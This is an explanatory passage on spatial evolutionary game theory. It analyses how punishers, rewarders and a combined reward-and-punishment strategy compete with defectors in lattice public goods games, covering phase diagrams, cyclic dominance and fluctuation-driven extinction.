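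In *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) estimated the outcome from a border with a step in it, where one side projects a row further than the other. At the corner of the step, the contributor and the defector next to it each meet contributors in 10 of their 20 places. Clustering therefore gives the contributor no advantage, and it needs an r above 5, just as in a well-mixed population. The simulated threshold is lower than this estimate but higher than the one from a straight border.

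The table below gives a contributor's lead over a neighbouring defector in four positions, again with r = 2.5, β = 0.55 and γ = 0.1. All the contributors nearby use the same strategy. A negative number means the defector is ahead.

| Position of the contributor | No incentives | Punisher | Rewarder | Combined strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone among defectors | −3.50 | −3.73 | −3.50 | −3.73 |
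| At the corner of a step | −2.50 | −1.38 | −1.38 | −0.25 |
| At a straight border | 0.50 | 1.29 | 1.96 | 2.75 |
| Inside a cluster, next to a lone defector | −3.50 | −0.80 | −1.48 | 1.23 |

No strategy helps a contributor who is alone. A single combined player does slightly worse than a single rewarder, because fining defectors lowers its payoff and nobody rewards it. But in a cluster, the combined strategy is by far the strongest. At the corner of a step, a combined player has a 38 per cent chance of passing its strategy to the defector, while a punisher or rewarder has only a 6 per cent chance. Combined players can also deal with a lone defector among them, whereas punishers and rewarders earn less than the defector does.

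Szolnoki and Perc ran a simulation with these values of r, β and γ, starting with a separate island of each strategy among defectors. The islands of punishers and rewarders shrank, and the island of combined players grew. The straight-border sum alone would have predicted growth for all three. It ranks the combined strategy correctly but doesn't give the threshold between growing and shrinking.

### The combined strategy against punishers

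Without defectors nearby, a punisher spends nothing, while a combined player spends γ in each group, or 5γ in total. On the lattice, the two can also receive different rewards.

Suppose a single punisher appears inside a cluster of combined players. All its co-players reward it, so it receives 5β. A combined player next to it receives only 4.5β, because the punisher fills two of its 20 co-player places and gives no reward. Giving rewards also reduces the combined player's payoff by 5γ. The punisher's payoff is therefore higher by 0.5β + 5γ, or 0.78 with the values used above, which gives it an 82 per cent chance of passing its strategy on to that neighbour.

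At a straight border between the two strategies, clustering can put a combined player ahead of a punisher, which could never happen in a well-mixed population. The combined player has other combined players in 13 of its places, while the punisher opposite has them in 7, so the combined player receives 3.25β and the punisher 1.75β. The combined player also gives up 5γ, which leaves it ahead by 1.5β − 5γ. This lead is positive when γ is less than 0.3β, and here it is 0.33.

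Szolnoki and Perc (2010), in *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, had already found that clustering can protect players who reward. In their game of rewarders, plain cooperators and defectors, the defectors died out when rewards were high and the cost of giving them was low enough, while rewarders and plain cooperators both survived. Rewarders survived by forming compact clusters, although plain cooperators would have replaced them in a well-mixed population. The case is closely comparable, because when there are no defectors, combined players act as rewarders and punishers act as plain cooperators.

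But this protection also depends on the shape of the border. At the corner of a step, both players receive the same rewards, and the punisher is ahead by the 5γ it saves. Even at a straight border, a punisher that is 0.33 behind still has about a one-in-three chance of passing its strategy across. The new punisher then sticks out into the combined players' row and is ahead of the combined players on either side by 0.5β + 5γ, the same lead it would have deep inside their territory. In the simulation with these values, punishers spread easily through the combined players' territory, even though the combined players had been gaining ground from defectors.

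## Which strategies survive on the lattice

Whether combined players take more sites from defectors than they lose to punishers depends on how strong fines and rewards are, how much they cost, and how productive contributions are. Szolnoki and Perc ran the game at many values of β and γ, for two values of r, and recorded which strategies remained once the shares had settled. Physicists call each set of surviving strategies a phase and name it after its members. In the phase D+P, for example, defectors and punishers share the lattice, and the other two strategies have died out.

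### How to read a phase diagram

A phase diagram shows these outcomes for games with different values of β, the strength of fines and rewards, and γ, their cost. β is on the horizontal axis and γ is on the vertical axis, so incentives are weak and costly near the upper left corner and strong and almost free near the lower right.

To see what happens at the line between two phases on the map, researchers keep γ fixed, raise β in small steps and plot each strategy's final share. If the transition is continuous, the share of a disappearing strategy falls smoothly to zero. Perc and colleagues give an example from a simpler game with defectors, punishers and plain cooperators, where r is 3.8, γ is 0.1 and the defectors disappear at a β of 0.3262. As β approaches that value, the defectors' share shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance raised to the power 0.584, so about a third of the remaining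 defectors disappear each time the distance halves.

If the transition is discontinuous, the strategies' shares jump. In the same game, plain cooperators are the only contributors while fines are weak, and punishers replace them completely once β passes a threshold. There is no range of β where both survive.

Jumps are hard to locate because simulations near them can require large lattices and long runs. *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2013) studies a game with two kinds of punisher. One always imposes the full fine, and the other imposes a larger fine when there are more punishers in the group. Close to one of the jumps, the full-fine punishers often needed more than a million Monte Carlo steps to take over a lattice with 1,600 sites per side, and on a smaller lattice they could die out by chance.

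In a well-mixed population, defectors, punishers and rewarders could balance only at one exact value of β, but on the lattice several strategies coexist across whole areas of the map. *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) explains this by the shape of clusters. When a change in β or γ gives one strategy a payoff advantage, the clusters change their typical size and outline. Players at the borders then have a different number of neighbours with the same strategy, which can partly cancel the advantage.

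### Two values of r

Without incentives, contributors survive when r is above 3.74 and replace defectors when it is above 5.49. Szolnoki and Perc chose r = 4.5, between these thresholds, and r = 2.5, below both. At r = 4.5, a contributor gets back 0.9 of each unit contributed and so loses only 0.1. At r = 2.5, the loss is 0.5.

The benchmarks also depend on how often players make mistakes in copying. *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations* reports that multiplying all payoffs by 0.266 raises the lower benchmark from 3.74 to 4.33. This has the same effect as raising K, the parameter for mistakes, from 0.5 to about 1.9. If players erred that often, r = 4.5 would be barely enough for unaided contributors to survive.

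### Mild conditions

At r = 4.5 and ordinary costs, rewarders and combined players both die out. As β rises or γ falls, the population passes from D to D+P and then to P. Defectors can take over even though r is above 3.74, because that benchmark applies to plain cooperators and this game has none. All its contributors bear the cost of fines, rewards or both, which is enough to eliminate them when fines and rewards are costly and weak.

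Players who reward survive only near the lower right corner of the map, in the phase P+(RB). Incentives there are strong and cost almost nothing, and defectors soon disappear. With nobody left to fine, R and B behave identically, which is why Szolnoki and Perc put them in brackets. Punishers then collect rewards without giving any, but rewarding costs so little that clusters of rewarding players can withstand this.

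Copying between R and B becomes random, equally likely in either direction. The same thing happened in the game with two kinds of punisher once only punishers were left. Szolnoki and Perc reported that patches of each kind then merged extremely slowly until one kind filled the lattice. The kind that was more common when the last of the other players died out was more likely to win. If R and B drift in the same way, chance will eventually remove one of them. A combined player that survives in P+(RB) has long since stopped punishing, so its survival is not evidence that rewarding and punishing together is an advantage.

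### Incentives that cost almost nothing

Szolnoki and Perc found a much greater variety of phases along the bottom edge of the map, where γ is roughly a thousandth of β. This strip is too thin to see at normal scale, so they drew it separately. Increasing β alone can cause as many as seven transitions between phases. Besides P, D+P and P+(RB), the strip contains D+B, D+P+B, D+P+R and a phase in which all four strategies survive. The strategies in these phases coexist steadily, without replacing one another in a cycle.

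One simulation by Szolnoki and Perc, with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.0015, shows how combined players become established. It started with separate patches of the strategies on a small lattice. After 100 steps, defectors had spread into the patches of punishers, rewarders and combined players without eliminating any of them. When the patches met, combined players invaded the mixture of punishers and defectors, which rewarders could not do. Combined players also gradually displaced the rewarders. Punishers survived among the combined players because they avoided the cost of rewarding. By step 8,700 the lattice had settled into a mixture of defectors, punishers and combined players (D+P+B).

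### Competing through a third party

In part of this strip, a small increase in β makes the population jump from D+P to D+B. Szolnoki and Perc attribute the jump to indirect territorial competition, in which two strategies compete against defectors separately and the more effective one eventually occupies the space.

Helbing and colleagues first described the process in a game that included plain cooperators and punishers. From a random start, players soon form small clusters of one strategy each, and defectors fill the space between them. Plain cooperators and punishers then have little direct contact, so whether each survives depends on how well it holds out against defectors. If fines are large enough relative to their cost, plain cooperators lose ground to defectors, and punishers quickly take it over. The plain cooperators eventually die out, although they might have beaten the punishers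 in a direct contest.

The shares jump because punishers eventually take all the territory that contributors can hold, even if they are only slightly better than combined players at resisting defectors. If a small change in β makes combined players slightly better, they take all of it instead.

The game with two kinds of punisher is a good test of this explanation. At r = 3.8, plain cooperators can survive among defectors, so punishers must compete with them for territory, and the change from plain cooperators to punishers is a jump. At r = 3.5, plain cooperators die out on their own, so punishers have no such rival and their share grows continuously from zero as fines increase. The two kinds of punisher still compete with each other, and the change from one to the other is still a jump. Szolnoki and Perc suggest that indirect competition of this kind always produces jumps.

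It does so only if the two rivals can't coexist. When Szolnoki and Perc raised β with γ fixed at 0.0007 in the four-strategy game, every transition was continuous. In the phases where punishers and combined players coexisted, punishers did slightly better.

Punishers (P) and combined players (B) must also compete directly. At a straight border, a combined player's lead over the defector opposite is larger than a punisher's by 3.25(β − γ), which is positive whenever incentives are worth more than they cost. If punishers and combined players never touched, combined players should therefore win over most of the parameter map, but at r = 4.5 they win only where γ is close to zero. When the two meet, the punisher benefits from not bearing the cost of rewarding. With γ = 0.1, this alone can give it a 73 per cent chance of passing its strategy to a combined player. With γ = 0.0015, the chance is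 only 50.4 per cent, so combined players can benefit from their larger lead over defectors.

### Harsh conditions

At r = 2.5, defectors take over a larger part of the map than at r = 4.5. The phases P and P+(RB) still exist, but they begin at higher values of β because stronger fines and rewards must make up for the lower return on contributions. The area where combined players survive is also much larger and is visible without magnification.

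Punishers' weakness probably explains most of this difference. At r = 4.5 they can coexist with defectors over a wide range of β and γ, which leaves combined players little room. At r = 2.5 the map has no D+P phase. Unless fines are strong enough to eliminate defectors, punishers lose to them, and so do rewarders. Combined players can still spread, even when costs aren't negligible. Their fines and rewards both add to their lead over defectors at a border, so stronger incentives can make up for higher costs.

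Szolnoki and Perc varied β at γ = 0.05. Only defectors survive at the lowest values. As β increases, combined players survive alongside them in a very narrow D+B phase. At slightly higher β, punishers also survive, forming the D+P+B phase. At r = 2.5, this phase is a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which defectors replace punishers, punishers replace combined players, and combined players replace defectors. As β increases further, the combined players' share fades to zero and only punishers remain.

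D+B is the clearest success for the combined strategy, because combined players survive against defectors without any other contributors. Szolnoki and Perc call it the only stable outcome of this kind. That is true at r = 2.5, but the same phase also appears in the thin strip at r = 4.5. The phase is narrow at r = 2.5 probably because of how punishers spread. They gain ground among combined players but lose it to defectors elsewhere. When combined players are barely surviving, punishers have little room in their clusters. Once β is high enough for the clusters to grow, punishers can spread through them.

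### All defectors or all combined players

When the cost γ is too high for the cycle to persist, the system enters a region that Szolnoki and Perc label D(B). With β = 0.55, this region begins above γ = 0.124. A random start there ends with combined players everywhere if punishers die out first, because combined players then replace the remaining defectors. If combined players die out first, defectors replace the punishers and fill the lattice.

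The line between D and D(B) marks where combined players would begin to beat defectors if no other strategies were on the lattice. Past this line, combined players can still lose, because punishers may eliminate them before they can beat the defectors.

Combined players also need luck to get started. In the game with individual and pool punishers, Szolnoki and colleagues describe how individual punishers can take over a lattice of defectors if a small colony survives by chance and exceeds a critical size, after which it spreads. Combined players probably need to do the same, since they earn less than a neighbouring defector when alone but more at a straight border. A larger lattice has more places where a big enough colony could form, so the odds of ending with combined players probably depend on lattice size.

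Other games have similar regions. Szolnoki and colleagues found that a population of defectors, plain cooperators and pool punishers at r = 3.5 could end up with either pool punishers or defectors alone.

A population of only combined players is an absorbing state, but it would not resist a newcomer who only punishes. If players occasionally tried a new strategy, punishers would spread and defectors could follow them. Combined players therefore succeed in D(B) only if punishers are completely absent.

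### How narrow is "narrow"?

Szolnoki and Perc conclude in their abstract that the combined strategy survives only in "very narrow and unrealistic parameter regions". But when they discuss r = 2.5, they describe a different map of the parameter space, writing that the regions where this strategy can prevail become "quite extensive" at lower values of r.

| Phase with combined players | At r = 4.5 | At r = 2.5 |
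|---|---|---|
| P+(RB) | Strong, nearly free incentives | The same, but at higher β |
| D+B | Only at negligible cost | A very narrow strip |
| D+P+B | Only at negligible cost, with steady shares | A much larger area, with cycling shares |
| D+P+R+B | Only at negligible cost | Not found |
| D(B) | Not found | At higher costs than the cycle |

At r = 4.5, "unrealistic" is a fair description. In the simulation that ended in D+P+B, an incentive was worth 67 times its cost, and elsewhere in the strip the ratio is nearer 1,000. *Quantitative determination of the level of cooperation in the presence of punishment* analyses an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher with a more ordinary ratio, in which every unit that a bystander spent on punishment took three units from the person punished.

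The description does not fit r = 2.5. With β = 0.55, the cycle lasts until γ reaches 0.124, where D(B) begins and incentives are worth about 4.4 times their cost. That ratio is not far from the one in the experiment. Szolnoki and Perc say any advantage of combining reward and punishment should be clearest under "extreme adversity", and they recommend that experimenters look for it there. But r = 2.5 is hardly extreme, since each contributed unit still returns half a unit to the giver, and a group in which everyone contributes gets back two and a half times what it put in.

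Szolnoki and Perc drew maps for only two values of r, so we don't know at which value the combined strategy stops being viable at realistic costs. It could be near 3.74, where contributors begin to survive without incentives, or well below it. The size of a region on the map also doesn't show how likely real groups are to fall in it, so a narrow region would matter a great deal if many groups had those values of β and γ.

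Szolnoki and Perc also conclude that punishment alone is generally much better at deterring defection than the combined strategy, whatever the value of r. But in their own simulation with separate islands at r = 2.5, combined players resisted defectors best and lost ground only because punishers could exploit them. The results for both values of r do support a weaker conclusion, that punishers usually do at least as well as combined players where the two meet.

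A later study supports the distinction between deterring defectors and surviving. In *Synergistic third-party rewarding and punishment in the public goods game*, Fang, Benko and colleagues (2019) had third parties supply the incentives. Under adverse conditions, rewards and punishment together sustained cooperation at a fairly low cost to the third parties, which neither could do alone. So the combination can work well when those who provide it don't have to compete with players who only punish.

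### What equal prices assume

To keep the contest fair, Szolnoki and Perc gave every player unlimited resources to spend on incentives and used the same β and γ for fines and rewards. Using the same values for both is only one of many possible cases, and it favours rewards. With β = 0.55 and γ = 0.1, a player who gives up 0.1 to reward someone makes that person better off by 0.55. Combined players therefore create extra wealth just by rewarding each other, while a fine makes both sides poorer.

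Separate prices show how much the combined strategy owes to this. Let a fine take up to f and cost up to c, and let a reward give up to h and cost up to k. At a straight border, fines and rewards add

1.75(f − c) + 3.25(h − k)

to a combined player's lead over the defector opposite. A punisher in a border of punishers gets only the part with f and c. If a reward is a plain transfer, as when one player hands another some money, h equals k and the part for rewards is zero. A combined player then does no better against the defector than a punisher would, although it still pays for rewards that punishers can collect. The large area where combined players survive at r = 2.5 therefore probably depends on rewards being worth more to those who receive them than to those who give them.

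The outcome also depends on who can receive rewards. Szolnoki and Perc report that if only players who reward others can receive rewards, rewarders can beat punishers when incentives are strong and reduce the giver's payoff only slightly. They find that players who both reward and punish still survive only where rewarders do.

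## The cycle of defectors, punishers and the combined strategy

In the D+P+B phase at r = 2.5, defectors take sites from punishers, punishers take them from combined players, and combined players take them from defectors. Researchers call this rock-paper-scissors relation cyclic dominance.

The border payoffs at β = 0.55 and γ = 0.1 fit this pattern. At the corner of a step, defectors have higher payoffs than punishers, and punishers have higher payoffs than combined players. Combined players have slightly lower payoffs than defectors there, but much higher payoffs at straight borders, so they gain territory overall.

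Two of these three invasions depend on the lattice. In a well-mixed population with the same values, only the invasion by punishers is possible, so no cycle forms.

### One turn of the waves

Szolnoki and Perc's simulation with separate islands used these values, and they published six snapshots of it. The starting pattern also had one island where punishers, rewarders and combined players were mixed. By step 100, punishers were spreading fast through this mixed island, which had no defectors to stop them. The island of combined players would have kept growing if punishers had never reached it.

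By step 1,800 the lattice had almost reached its final pattern, with waves of the three surviving strategies travelling across it. The last three snapshots, from steps 4,100 to 4,610, show one turn of the cycle. Punishers first spread easily through the areas that combined players held. With the combined players gone, the punishers there were exposed to defectors, who replaced them. Combined players then advanced into the defectors' territory, and by step 4,610 the lattice looked much as it had at step 1,800.

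As these waves pass, a player first rewards and punishes, then only punishes, then defects, and then returns to the combined strategy by copying a neighbour.

### How combined players survive the rival that beats them

Punishers can't eliminate combined players because defectors keep eliminating punishers. A simple model shows how strong this protection is. Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues (2014), in *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games*, give the balance point of a well-mixed cycle in which each type replaces another at a fixed rate. Let u be the rate at which combined players replace defectors, v the rate at which defectors replace punishers, and w the rate at which punishers replace combined players. The three types balance when their shares are

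- combined players: v/(u + v + w)
- punishers: u/(u + v + w)
- defectors: w/(u + v + w).

If u, v and w are 1, 2 and 3, a third of the population are combined players, a sixth are punishers and half are defectors. If punishers start replacing combined players twice as fast, so that w rises to 6, the punishers' share falls to a ninth and the defectors' share rises to two thirds. Each type's share depends most directly on how fast the type it beats replaces the type that beats it, so combined players do well when defectors replace punishers quickly.

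This explains why, in the phase diagram at γ = 0.05, stronger fines and rewards eventually eliminate the combined players even though they increase those players' lead over defectors. Stronger fines also protect punishers from defectors, so v falls towards zero and the combined players' share falls with it.

Szolnoki and colleagues found a similar effect in their game with defectors, plain cooperators and pool punishers, who pay into a fund for fining defectors. Plain cooperators replace pool punishers, pool punishers replace defectors, and defectors replace plain cooperators. Raising the fine at r = 2 reduced the pool punishers' share, because it weakened defectors and so left more plain cooperators to exploit the pool punishers.

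On the lattice, the rates vary with the shape of the borders. The simple model can be a rough guide to which way a strategy's share will move, but it can't be used to predict the cost at which a strategy will disappear.

### Two ways for the cycle to end

Raising the cost γ helps defectors most. When γ rises from 0.1 to 0.124 at β = 0.55, a defector's lead at a corner grows from 1.38 to 1.44 over a punisher and from 0.25 to 0.37 over a combined player. A punisher's lead over a combined player also grows, from 0.50 to 0.62. How the cycle ends depends on β.

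Szolnoki and Perc found that at β = 0.37, the average shares of punishers and combined players both fall as γ rises. The punishers' share falls smoothly to zero, which breaks the cycle. The simple model is consistent with these results, because u falls while v and w rise.

The game with pool punishers suggests how this happens on the lattice. Near one edge of its cyclic phase, Szolnoki and colleagues saw islands of pool punishers growing among defectors, while defectors destroyed small islands of plain cooperators, who exploit pool punishers. Most of the plain cooperators' islands vanished, and plain cooperators survived only when one of their islands touched a growing island of pool punishers and spread through it. Similarly, punishers in the four-strategy game must reach new combined players before defectors replace them, which gets harder as combined players become scarcer.

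At β = 0.55, by contrast, all three average shares stay well above zero until the cycle ends. As γ approaches 0.1242, the shares swing more and more widely around their averages, until one strategy dies out and a single strategy fills the lattice. This transition is discontinuous and can hardly be predicted from the averages.

### Measuring the swings

To measure the swings, Szolnoki and Perc recorded the defectors' share ρ at M moments after the simulation had settled, and calculated

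χ = (L²/M) × Σ (ρ − average ρ)²,

where L is the number of sites along each side of the lattice. The sum divided by M is the variance of the defectors' share, so χ is this variance multiplied by the number of players.

They found that χ grows in proportion to 1/(0.1242 − γ), a divergence with exponent 1. Halving the distance to the critical cost doubles χ and increases the typical swing, which depends on the square root of χ, by about 40 per cent. The critical cost, 0.1242, is uncertain by about 0.0006.

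The values of χ were the same on lattices of different sizes, so Szolnoki and Perc conclude that the growing swings in their game are not an effect of lattice size. Larger rock-paper-scissors systems usually swing less because distant regions are at different stages of the cycle. Defectors may be spreading in one region while they retreat in another, and the changes largely cancel out. If the growing swings came only from using too small a lattice, a larger one would remove them.

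This is true of the divergence, but not of the swings at a given cost. χ already includes the number of players, so the same χ on a larger lattice means a smaller variance. If χ is 400, the defectors' share typically strays 5 percentage points from its average on a lattice of 400 sites a side, but only 2.5 points on one of 800 sites a side. The swings are therefore still smaller on a larger lattice, as in other spatial cycles. But a larger lattice can't prevent the divergence, because χ follows the same curve towards the same critical cost whatever the lattice's size.

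The same formula suggests that a smaller population would lose a strategy further below the critical cost of 0.1242. If a swing of a certain size is enough to eliminate a strategy, this distance is proportional to 1/L², so halving the lattice's width would quadruple it. This is only an estimate, because the formula may fail when swings become very large, but it agrees with Szolnoki and Perc's warning that the cycle can easily collapse near the edge of its range if the lattice is too small.

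### Movement and long-range contact

Swings can also grow when distant parts of a population influence each other. In their review of cyclic dominance, Szolnoki and colleagues describe rock-paper-scissors games on lattices with permanent links added between distant players. The shares of the three strategies then swing together, even in very large populations. With enough such links, the swings become so wide that the population always ends up with a single strategy.

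Movement can have the same effect. In *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007) simulated three species on a lattice with some empty sites. Individuals could kill a neighbour of the species they dominate, reproduce into an empty site, or move to an adjacent site, swapping places with any occupant. When they moved slowly, all three species survived in rotating spiral waves. Faster movement made the spirals wider, until they no longer fitted on the lattice and only one species was left.

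With equal rates of killing and reproduction, this happened once an individual explored more than about 0.045 per cent of the lattice per generation, or about 18 sites on a 200 by 200 lattice. Reichenbach and colleagues estimated that *E. coli* bacteria on a Petri dish could move fast enough to cross this threshold if they grew on a sufficiently soft gel.

Szolnoki and Perc's lattice has no empty sites. In *Three- and four-state rock-paper-scissors games with diffusion*, Peltomäki and Alava (2008) compared lattices with and without empty sites and found that spirals did not form when every site was always occupied. Fast movement still eliminated two of the three species, so these extinctions do not depend on spirals. In both cases, the highest rate of movement at which all three species survived grew in proportion to the number of sites.

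*Learning strategies for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance* (2025) links the risk of extinction to correlations over longer distances. When populations across larger regions rise and fall together, there are fewer independent regions whose fluctuations can cancel out, so a species is more likely to die out by chance. *Investigating Mobility in Spatial Biodiversity Models through Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (2025) uses a lattice with a million sites to keep such extinctions rare.

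The players in Szolnoki and Perc's model never move. If they did, movement would probably harm the combined strategy more than it harms a species in these ecological models, because each species keeps its advantage over the next however much the population mixes. Combined players can beat defectors only in clusters, so movement could remove one of the three invasions as well as widen the swings.

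### Cycles in well-mixed populations

Even when a cycle exists in a well-mixed population, it may not last. In the simple model with fixed rates, the shares of the three types in an infinitely large population circle their balance point forever, in swings of constant size. In a finite population, chance makes these swings grow. Szolnoki and colleagues report that two of the three types die out after a time proportional to the number of individuals.

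Under the "law of the weakest", the type that replaces its victims most slowly is the most likely to survive. If combined players are slow to replace defectors, punishers have few combined players to exploit. Punishers therefore tend to be rare and are likely to die out first. Combined players can then replace the defectors, even if they do so slowly.

*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) sets out the conditions for a wider class of cycles in well-mixed populations. Players in the model defend democratic institutions, disrupt them, or tolerate disruption while penalising those who confront it. When nearly everyone uses one strategy, one of the two rare strategies grows and the other declines. The three possible majorities therefore give three growth rates and three rates of decline, and the outcome depends on whether the product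 of the growth rates or the product of the rates of decline is larger.

| Comparison of the products | Result in an infinite population | Time until a finite population of N loses a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rates larger | Swings shrink to a steady mixture | Grows exponentially with N |
| Equal | Swings keep their size | Grows in proportion to N |
| Rates of decline larger | Swings keep growing | Grows with the logarithm of N |

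In the last case, a larger population gives little protection against losing a strategy. Topaz simulated an example in which a population of 1,000 typically lost its first strategy after about 100 generations, and a population of 100,000 after about 230. In one generation, each player gets one chance on average to copy someone.

These conditions don't predict the critical cost of 0.1242, which Szolnoki and Perc found by simulation, because the cycle of defectors, punishers and combined players doesn't exist in a well-mixed population. But the well-mixed models also support the general point that a cycle in which each strategy beats the next can either stabilize or collapse.

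### When one strategy disappears

A strategy's average share is a poor guide to how close it comes to extinction. Suppose punishers make up 30 per cent on average of two populations, each with 100 players. Their share varies between 28 and 32 per cent in the first population and between 2 and 60 per cent in the second. The second is regularly down to two punishers, and a couple of chance events could remove them. To judge whether a mixture is safe, we need to know the lowest share each strategy reaches and how many players that is.

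If any one strategy dies out, the cycle ends and the strategy it used to beat takes over. A chance event among a few punishers can therefore determine whether everyone ends up contributing or nobody does.

A lost strategy can return if players sometimes switch to a strategy that none of their neighbours uses. In Topaz's simulations, occasional random switching kept the cycle going. With 1,000 players, disruptors regained a majority about once every 50 generations when one in 100 updates was random, and about once every 1,800 generations when one in 100,000 updates was random.

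On the lattice, random switching would help combined players less than it would help punishers or defectors, because combined players need to start as a group to spread. At β = 0.55 and γ = 0.1, a single combined player among defectors has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing its strategy to a given neighbour when the computer compares the two.

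## Adding cooperators who neither reward nor punish

Plain cooperators (C) only contribute, so they save what the other contributors spend on punishing and rewarding. Szolnoki and Perc excluded them from the four-strategy game for that reason, but leaving them out protects some strategies more than others.

Punishers (P) benefit most. A plain cooperator in a punisher's place would contribute as much and benefit from the same fines without paying for them. The combined strategy (B) benefits less, because punishers already exploit it in much the same way. Where there are no defectors, a punisher spends nothing, so inside a cluster of combined players it earns as much as a plain cooperator would. With β = 0.55 and γ = 0.1, either would earn 0.78 more than a neighbouring combined player.

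At r = 2.5, a plain cooperator at the corner of a step has a payoff 2.50 lower than the defector next to it, while a punisher's is 1.38 lower. Defectors would therefore replace plain cooperators faster than they replace punishers. In the simple model of the cycle, combined players do better when their exploiters are quickly replaced by defectors, so plain cooperators may harm them less than punishers do.

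At r = 4.5, plain cooperators can survive without rewards or punishment, so adding them would turn the D phase into D+C even where incentives are too weak to matter. Punishers would then have to displace plain cooperators as well as hold out against defectors.

### Punishers against plain cooperators

The earlier examples of continuous and discontinuous transitions come from simulations in *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010). At r = 3.8, rising fines take the population from D+C to D+P and then to P. When the cost of punishing exceeds about 0.65, the D+P phase disappears, but a large enough fine still leaves only punishers. When r is too low for plain cooperators to survive, rising fines take the population from defectors alone to punishers alone, with a D+P phase in between only at the higher of these r values.

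Punishers win by indirect territorial competition, which depends on punishers and plain cooperators occupying separate areas. In one run with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, many of the first small islands of contributors contained both kinds. Away from defectors, the two kinds earn the same and copy each other at random. Random copying soon leaves only one kind on a small island, though it would take a very long time to do so in a large area.

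Punishers can win in this way even when a fine takes less from the defector than it costs the punisher. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) studies a similar game that also includes defectors who punish contributors. At r = 3.8 and γ = 0.4, punishers replaced plain cooperators once β passed 0.229, and eliminated the defectors at β = 0.361. One reason is that many punishers share the cost of fining the same defector. A lone defector inside a cluster of punishers loses 5β in total, while a punisher next to it loses only 0.5γ.

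If fines are so strong that defectors die out early, punishers and plain cooperators then copy each other at random over large areas. In their game with moral and "immoral" punishers, Helbing and colleagues found that punishers eventually win here too, because they are already in the majority when the last defector disappears. This takes extremely long, but a little random switching between strategies speeds it up by producing new defectors, who take sites from plain cooperators more easily than from punishers. In a well-mixed population, random drift towards plain cooperation instead leaves punishers open to invasion. Leaving plain cooperators out of the model therefore matters less for punishers on a lattice than in a well-mixed population.

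### Rewarders against plain cooperators

Rewarders (R) find it harder to survive, because they still bear the cost of rewarding after the defectors have gone. In an earlier game with rewarders, plain cooperators and defectors, Szolnoki and Perc showed that compact clusters can protect rewarders. The outcome depends heavily on r, which affects the phases they found as they increased the reward at low cost.

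| r | Phases as the reward increases | Effect on defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | D, D+R, R, D+C+R, C+R | They die out, return and die out again |
| 3.5 | D, D+R, D+C+R, C+R | Their share falls, rises to about 19 per cent and then falls to zero |
| 4.4 | D+C, D+R, D+C+R, C+R | Their share falls steadily |

At r = 2.0 and γ = 0.01, moderate rewards leave only rewarders on the lattice. When β passes 0.775, rewards are large enough for plain cooperators to coexist with rewarders, and defectors return because they can exploit the plain cooperators. Defectors die out again only when β reaches about 0.873. Between these two values, the population cooperates less than it does with moderate rewards.

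The three strategies in this range form a cycle in which defectors replace plain cooperators, rewarders replace defectors, and plain cooperators replace rewarders because they receive rewards without giving any. Raising r to 3.5 helps both kinds of contributor, but it also lets more plain cooperators survive for defectors to exploit, so defectors do better than at r = 2.0.

This cycle closely resembles the one of defectors, punishers and combined players, with rewarders in place of combined players and plain cooperators in place of punishers. Plain cooperators can therefore exploit a rewarding strategy without destroying it, as long as defectors limit the number of plain cooperators.

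At r = 4.4, plain cooperators can survive among defectors without any rewards, so they compete with rewarders for territory. A tiny difference in the reward can then decide which of the two replaces the other. With γ = 0.001, plain cooperators eventually replaced rewarders when β was 0.003, and rewarders replaced plain cooperators when it was 0.004.

Szolnoki and Perc concluded that, to work as well as fines, rewards must be worth much more relative to their cost. Players using the combined strategy therefore find rewarding harder to sustain than punishing.

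### Punishers, rewarders and plain cooperators together

Nguyen and colleagues put both kinds of specialist on a 100 × 100 lattice with defectors and plain cooperators. Each player met its four neighbours in separate prisoner's dilemmas. Two cooperators earned 3 each, and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned 0. Fines and rewards had the same strength and the same cost, each between 0 and 3. Each run lasted 100,000 steps.

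Without an outside institution, all four strategies survived only when incentives were strong and had a low cost, and only defectors remained when incentives were weak and had a high cost. Defectors were present in every outcome, unlike in the public goods games above, where strong enough incentives removed them. At a cost of 0.6, cooperation fell almost to zero when an incentive was worth 0.4 or 1, and survived to a useful degree only when it was worth 3.

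Punishers did more than rewarders to sustain cooperation. Part of the evidence comes from runs in which an institution charged particular strategies. With a cost of 0.6 and an incentive worth 3, clusters of punishers survived when the institution charged defectors and rewarders, and clusters of rewarders survived when it charged defectors and punishers. The clusters of punishers maintained about twice as much cooperation.

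Rewarders increased total payoff more than punishers did, because rewards can create wealth while fines only destroy it. When rewarders were present, punishers added almost nothing to the total. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) reports the same trade-off in models with one kind of incentive at a time. In those models, punishment usually produced more cooperation, especially when payoffs had less influence on which strategies players copied, but reward usually produced a higher total payoff.

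The combined strategy would supply both effects, but Nguyen and colleagues did not include it. Their results are also weak evidence of which mixtures would last in a large population. Their lattice had 10,000 players, whereas Szolnoki and Perc used at least 160,000, so a strategy could more easily disappear by chance. Some runs also had not settled. At a cost of 0.6, cooperation was still declining after tens of thousands of steps, even with an institution fining defectors. The shares averaged over the last 1,000 steps may therefore differ from those the population would eventually reach.

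### Where the combined strategy would fit

None of these simulations included combined players, but a general equation can be used to estimate how they would do. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) derives it for populations in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. The equation assumes weak selection, meaning that payoffs only slightly influence whom players copy. A strategy's growth then depends on its payoff in a well-mixed population plus a correction for living near others who use the same strategy.

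Wang and colleagues used the equation to find how large a fine must be for a few punishers to spread among defectors. With four neighbours, and in the notation of the four-strategy game, the condition is

β > (20/3)(1 − r/5) + (17/3)γ.

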